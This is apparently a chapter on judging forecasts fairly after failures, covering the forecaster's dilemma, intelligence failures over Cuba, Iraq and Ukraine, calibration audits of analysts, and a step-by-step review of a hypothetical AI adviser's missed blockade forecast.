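Even reviewers free of both biases will reach the wrong conclusion if they examine forecasts only after disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that always predicting calamity then becomes a good strategy. They cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

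Lerch and colleagues simulated the best possible forecaster and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 observations, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67), but on the highest 5% of observations it was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

The same thing happens with blockades. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives 900 disputes a 2% chance of leading to a blockade and another 100 a 20% chance. About 18 blockades follow in the first group and 20 in the second. An alarmist gives all 1,000 disputes a 90% chance. If a government reviews only the 38 blockades, the alarmist has an average Brier score of 0.01 and the perfect forecaster has 0.79. Over all 1,000 disputes, the alarmist has 0.78 and the perfect forecaster has 0.03.

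The perfect forecaster also gave the 38 blockades an average probability of only 11%, and nearly half of them followed a forecast of 2%. A commission that read only the files on those blockades would find one apparent failure after another. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, never by what happened. Of all 900 forecasts of 2%, 18 were followed by a blockade, which is exactly 2%.

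Agencies that undergo repeated post-mortems can swing between opposite errors. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, cite the term "accountability ping-pong" for this pattern. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than US agencies had believed. Eleven years later the same agencies overestimated it.

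### Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962 US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They recognised that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable advantage from putting nuclear missiles there, but judged that this would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. The first missiles had already arrived, and a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

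The judgement rested on two assumptions. The first was that Moscow did not station such missiles outside its own territory, but historians established after the cold war that it had briefly placed some in East Germany in 1959. The second was that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would see the risk of an American reaction much as Washington did.

Some of the error came from missing evidence. After China shot down a U-2 on 9 September, officials restricted flights over Cuba, and for about five weeks no plane photographed the area where the Soviets were building missile sites. The most credible sightings of missile transporters reached Washington after the agencies had finished the estimate. Analysts also had reason to distrust such sightings, since CIA files held more than 200 pre-1962 reports of missile activity in Cuba, all false or mistaken.

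The president's board of intelligence advisers reviewed the case in early 1963. It put much of the blame on a "malfunction of the analytic process", meaning a failure in how analysts assessed and reported warning signs. Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, argued in 1964 that Khrushchev had made the mistake, by misjudging how the Americans would respond, and that analysts could not be expected to foresee every blunder by an opponent.

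Kent's defence is reasonable, but it can't be tested because the estimate gave no probability. If he thought there was a 20% chance of missiles, he was unlucky, and the estimate should have included that figure. If he thought the chance was 1%, he relied too heavily on a rule about Soviet behaviour drawn from few cases. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that missiles were coming because he thought the Soviets' new air defences must be there to protect something important. But he gave no number either, and Moscow had supplied similar air defences to other countries without sending ballistic missiles. The outcome favours McCone, but nobody can calculate by how much.

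An earlier failure over Cuba lay mainly in how officials expressed their certainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, military planners put its chance of success at about 30%. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Post-mortem reviewers who looked only at the invasion's failure might have blamed the planners' judgement, even though the planners had thought failure more likely than success.

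### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They expressed high confidence that its weapons programmes were continuing and in some areas expanding. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The main assumption, that Saddam Hussein still had weapons and was hiding them, was almost impossible to disprove because analysts could read a lack of evidence as successful concealment. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" on almost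 everything about Iraq's weapons, and blamed poor collection, weak analysis and a failure to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was.

When Iraq tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, CIA analysts concluded that it wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to conventional rockets, and they were right. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, suggests that asking how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made the analysts' error worse. He thinks they should have divided the probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

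Some invented figures show why the rocket explanation mattered. Suppose Iraq was 90% likely to seek such tubes if it had a nuclear programme, and 80% likely if it was only making rockets. The evidence then favours a nuclear programme by only 1.125 to 1, so an analyst who started at 50% should move to 53%. An analyst who forgot the rockets, and gave a country without a nuclear programme only a 5% chance of seeking the tubes, would move from 50% to 95%.

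The political scientist Robert Jervis objected to the official reviews inferring a bad process from a wrong answer. In a 2006 article and his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, he agreed that the analysts had made serious mistakes and had been far too certain, but argued that better analysis would probably still have concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors before, and was enduring ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed. He had in fact got rid of the weapons but kept behaving as if he might have them, partly to deter Iran, and that explanation seemed less plausible. Jervis also criticised the reviews for studying only a failure. If analysts make the same kinds of mistakes when they are right, those mistakes cannot fully explain their failures.

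Jervis separates the direction of a judgement from its strength. Suppose the evidence justified a 75% chance that Iraq had the weapons and analysts conveyed 95%. Both figures favoured the wrong conclusion, but the first left a 25% chance that Iraq had no weapons and the second only 5%, so the outcome favours the 75% forecast by 5 to 1. His defence is weaker for the months after the estimate. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and made several hundred inspections without finding stockpiles, which should have lowered the probability, but the agencies did not formally revise their estimate.

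### Ukraine, 2022

US agencies detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine months in advance, and on 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. But American officials also wrongly expected a quick Russian victory. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but Ukraine held the city.

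The second judgement rested on the assumptions that Russia's forces would perform about as well as their numbers and equipment suggested, and that Ukraine's would not hold out for long. General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and that this was "a bad assessment on my part". He later said the agencies had never formally concluded that Ukrainians lacked that will, and had mainly doubted their capacity to resist such a large force. The agencies began reviewing how they judge foreign armies after senators pointed out that they had made the opposite mistake a few months earlier by overestimating the Afghan government's forces.

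The evidence about Russian troops was excellent, so the error was mostly in inferring performance from equipment. The stated certainty was probably also too high, because an army's will to fight is hard to observe before a war. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024) that outside experts made much the same mistake by concentrating on Russian equipment and doctrine and knowing too little about Ukraine.

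French intelligence made the reverse error. General Thierry Burkhard, France's military chief, said in March 2022 that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They judged the cost correctly but wrongly assumed that Putin did too.

If reviewers scored only the forecasts of the invasion, the Americans would get full marks and the French none. That score would leave out how well each had forecast the war itself. Suppose an American-style forecaster had given 90% to an invasion and 90% to a quick Russian victory if it came, while a French-style forecaster had given 20% and 30%. The first forecaster gave the actual sequence, an invasion without a quick victory, a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The second gave it 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. On these invented figures, the forecaster who missed the invasion does slightly better, by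 about 1.6 to 1. The two forecasts would also have led to different mistakes. A government that relied on the first might have evacuated its embassy in good time but seen little point in sending heavy weapons.

### Four audits of complete records

Judged by Cuba alone, Kent's office looks poor, and *Beacon and Warning* (2018) calls its overall predictive record "decidedly mixed". But in the same years it did well at judging which countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) graded US judgements on that question from 1957 to 1966, which were supervised by the board Kent headed, and found close to 80% of them correct. The judgements were 81% accurate in 1961 and 85% accurate in 1963, the years on either side of the missile crisis.

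Only an audit can put a famous failure in proportion like this. Four of them cover analysts or officials:

| Audit | What it graded | Where the probabilities came from | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports | Numbers that analysts recorded internally | Underconfident |
| Miller | 199 US judgements on nuclear proliferation | Wording of the estimates, converted to numbers | Overconfident at first, then much better |
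| US intelligence reports, 2018 | 99 forecasts on many subjects | Numbers inferred by other analysts who read the reports | Poorly calibrated |
| Friedman | About 63,000 quick answers from 1,894 officials | Mostly numbers given in a survey | Very overconfident |

The Canadian forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than the outcomes warranted, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. In a follow-up on 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* again reported very good calibration with some underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy questions explained the result.

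Mandel and Barnes found that replacing each probability with a more extreme one from the analysts' own scale would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But the correction turned every 10% into 0%. That may improve an average score, but it would be dangerous in a warning system, because a minister would see an unlikely attack rated as impossible. The analysts' scale also had no value between 0% and 10%, so they could not have recorded a 2% forecast. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

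Miller's data contain a better test of extreme claims. According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, judgements that analysts stated as certain in 1957 and 1958 proved correct only 43% of the time. From 1960 to 1966 the figure was 94%. Even in that later period, three of the 35 events analysts had ruled out happened. With so few cases, the true rate of such errors is uncertain, but it was probably well above zero.

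Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures and tests several other explanations in the appendix. One is a formal post-mortem on the late discovery of Israel's nuclear programme. It recommended collecting and sharing more intelligence, but it was finished in January 1961, after accuracy had already jumped from 56% in 1958 to 92% in 1960. New spy satellites don't explain the change either, because they mostly watched countries other than those on which the estimates had improved. The case for learning is plausible, but it rests partly on ruling out alternatives, and all 199 judgements came from seven estimates on one subject.

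Friedman's study is much larger, but most of its questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, mostly military officers, answered 30 to 40 questions each at four defence colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

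They also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question suggested. For example, half the officials might estimate the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State, and the other half the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but over 280 questions they came to 110%. The coherence check on opposite questions can reveal the same bias in an AI adviser.

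Friedman had a randomly chosen group first spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. The gain is impressive for two minutes of reading, although the group still did worse than someone who always said 50%. He tested people only once, so he could not tell whether the improvement lasts.

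### Why the audits disagree

The Canadian analysts had time, expertise and access to colleagues, and their managers reviewed each forecast. The analysts also expected to defend their judgements to sceptical readers, which Mandel and Barnes suggest made them cautious. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, often on subjects outside their work. He describes the results as a measure of intuition, so they do not show that official intelligence reports are equally overconfident. They do suggest that a minister might be overconfident when he has an hour to decide and nobody checks his judgement.

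The choice of questions matters too. Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts and could avoid precise claims about matters they did not understand, but the officials surveyed could not. People usually look more overconfident on hard questions, and a set with many surprising answers would make almost anyone look poorly calibrated. However, the Canadian analysts were more cautious on hard questions than on easy ones, which suggests their working conditions explain at least part of the difference.

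Converting words to numbers adds another source of error. For the 99 US forecasts, five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each one implied. When two or more read the same report, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on about a quarter of the questions. In a later reanalysis, the readers' estimates correlated strongly with their own opinions, so the readers may have caused some of the poor calibration. Friedman's summary is that the forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. It should carry less weight than the Canadian result, because the Canadian analysts recorded their own probabilities.

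Every audit of written reports also has to leave some forecasts out. In Canada, 16% of the forecasts were worded too vaguely to be given a number, and about 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. Miller set aside 21% of the judgements as too vague to test. If analysts are vaguest when they are least sure, the remaining forecasts will look better than the full set. Mandel and Barnes checked this by treating each vague forecast as a 50% probability, which worsened the average Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.097.

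A ministry cannot infer from these results which way its AI adviser errs. A correction that improved the Canadian forecasts would have worsened the officials' answers, so the ministry has to audit its own system. Human analysts have resisted such audits. MITRE, a US research organisation, recorded several of their objections, including that when a forecast event doesn't happen, the forecast could have been either good or bad. That is true of one forecast but not of several hundred. Others argued that analysts who wait until they are confident will warn too late. But analysts can warn early by giving a low probability, and an auditor can score a 10% warning as easily as a 90% one. According to Friedman, US agencies have also feared that accuracy data would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Because of the forecaster's dilemma, that fear is reasonable if outsiders see only the failures.

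### Reviewing the blockade forecast

Suppose that the state mobilises on 3 April, warns merchant ships on 12 April and has turned back more than ten ships by 24 April. The adviser gave 2% on 1 March and raised its forecast to 10% on 4 April. In June the government asks for a review. People who did not buy the system, run it or act on its advice should carry it out, in this order:

1. Settle the question. The official named in the log checks the ship-tracking data against the recorded definition. If the blockade does not meet that definition, the forecast scores as a success, and the reviewers should ask why the definition missed the event that the minister cared about.

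2. Fix what was known. The reviewers list the evidence available on 1 March, with the date on which each item arrived, before reading anything written after the blockade. Telling them to ignore the outcome will not be enough. The ministry could give outside analysts the file with names and places disguised, mixed with files from disputes that ended quietly, and ask for a probability for each. If their estimates for the blockade file cluster around 3%, the adviser's 2% was a reasonable reading of the evidence. If they cluster around 15%, it probably was not.

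3. Rerun the logged model, if it still exists, on the saved documents. The first runs should change nothing, to check that the model still gives about 2%. The reviewers then change one thing at a time. Suppose that a report of coastguard exercises existed on 1 March but the search missed it, and that adding it raises the forecast to 8%. The main fault was then in the evidence. If the report was already among the documents and the model dismissed it, the fault was in the reasoning. If most runs gave 9% and the supplier's software reduced the published figure to 2%, the fault was in the stated certainty. A newer model is no substitute, because it may have learned about the blockade in training.

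4. Score each step. If the rival also logged its steps, the largest part of the evidence against the adviser comes from the second, where it gave only a 25% chance of a warning to ships after mobilisation. The reviewers should also check what the minister could still do when the forecast changed. By the time the adviser raised its forecast to 10%, the minister judged that the fleet could no longer arrive in time. That may be a fault in where the navy keeps its ships, and a better forecasting model might not have fixed it.

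5. Compare the adviser with the rival that the ministry chose beforehand. The blockade favours the rival's 20% by 10 to 1. If the log contains five rival forecasts, of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the reviewers must not pick the highest one afterwards. Unless the ministry had a reason in advance to trust one more than the others, they can average the five. The average is 7.6%, and the ratio against the adviser falls to 3.8 to 1.

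6. Examine similar forecasts that did not fail. Suppose that the same two forecasters had also given 2% and 20% to ten other disputes, all of which ended quietly. Each quiet dispute favours the adviser by 1.225 to 1, so over all eleven the evidence favours the rival by only about 1.3 to 1. The reviewers should also look at the adviser's 2% forecasts that had no rival. If there were 60 and blockades followed in three of them, the total of four in 61 would favour a true rate of 6% over 2% by about 7.5 to 1. If only one of the 60 had led to a blockade, the record would slightly favour 2%. Finally, the reviewers should apply the checks from the third step to a few quiet disputes. If the adviser dismissed a relevant report in most of those as well, that habit is worth fixing, but it does not explain why this forecast failed.

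7. Report a likelihood ratio. In this case, the reviewers could write that the outcome was ten times as probable on the rival's forecast as on the adviser's, and that the ratio over all eleven shared disputes was 1.3 to 1. A minister who had begun with 10% credence in the rival's model would raise it to 53% on the blockade alone, but to only 13% on the full set. The report should judge the decision separately, using what the minister knew on 2 March, and list the faults that the reviewers found with the evidence for each. If a newspaper asks whether the adviser was right or wrong, the ministry can give it the two ratios and the number of disputes behind them.
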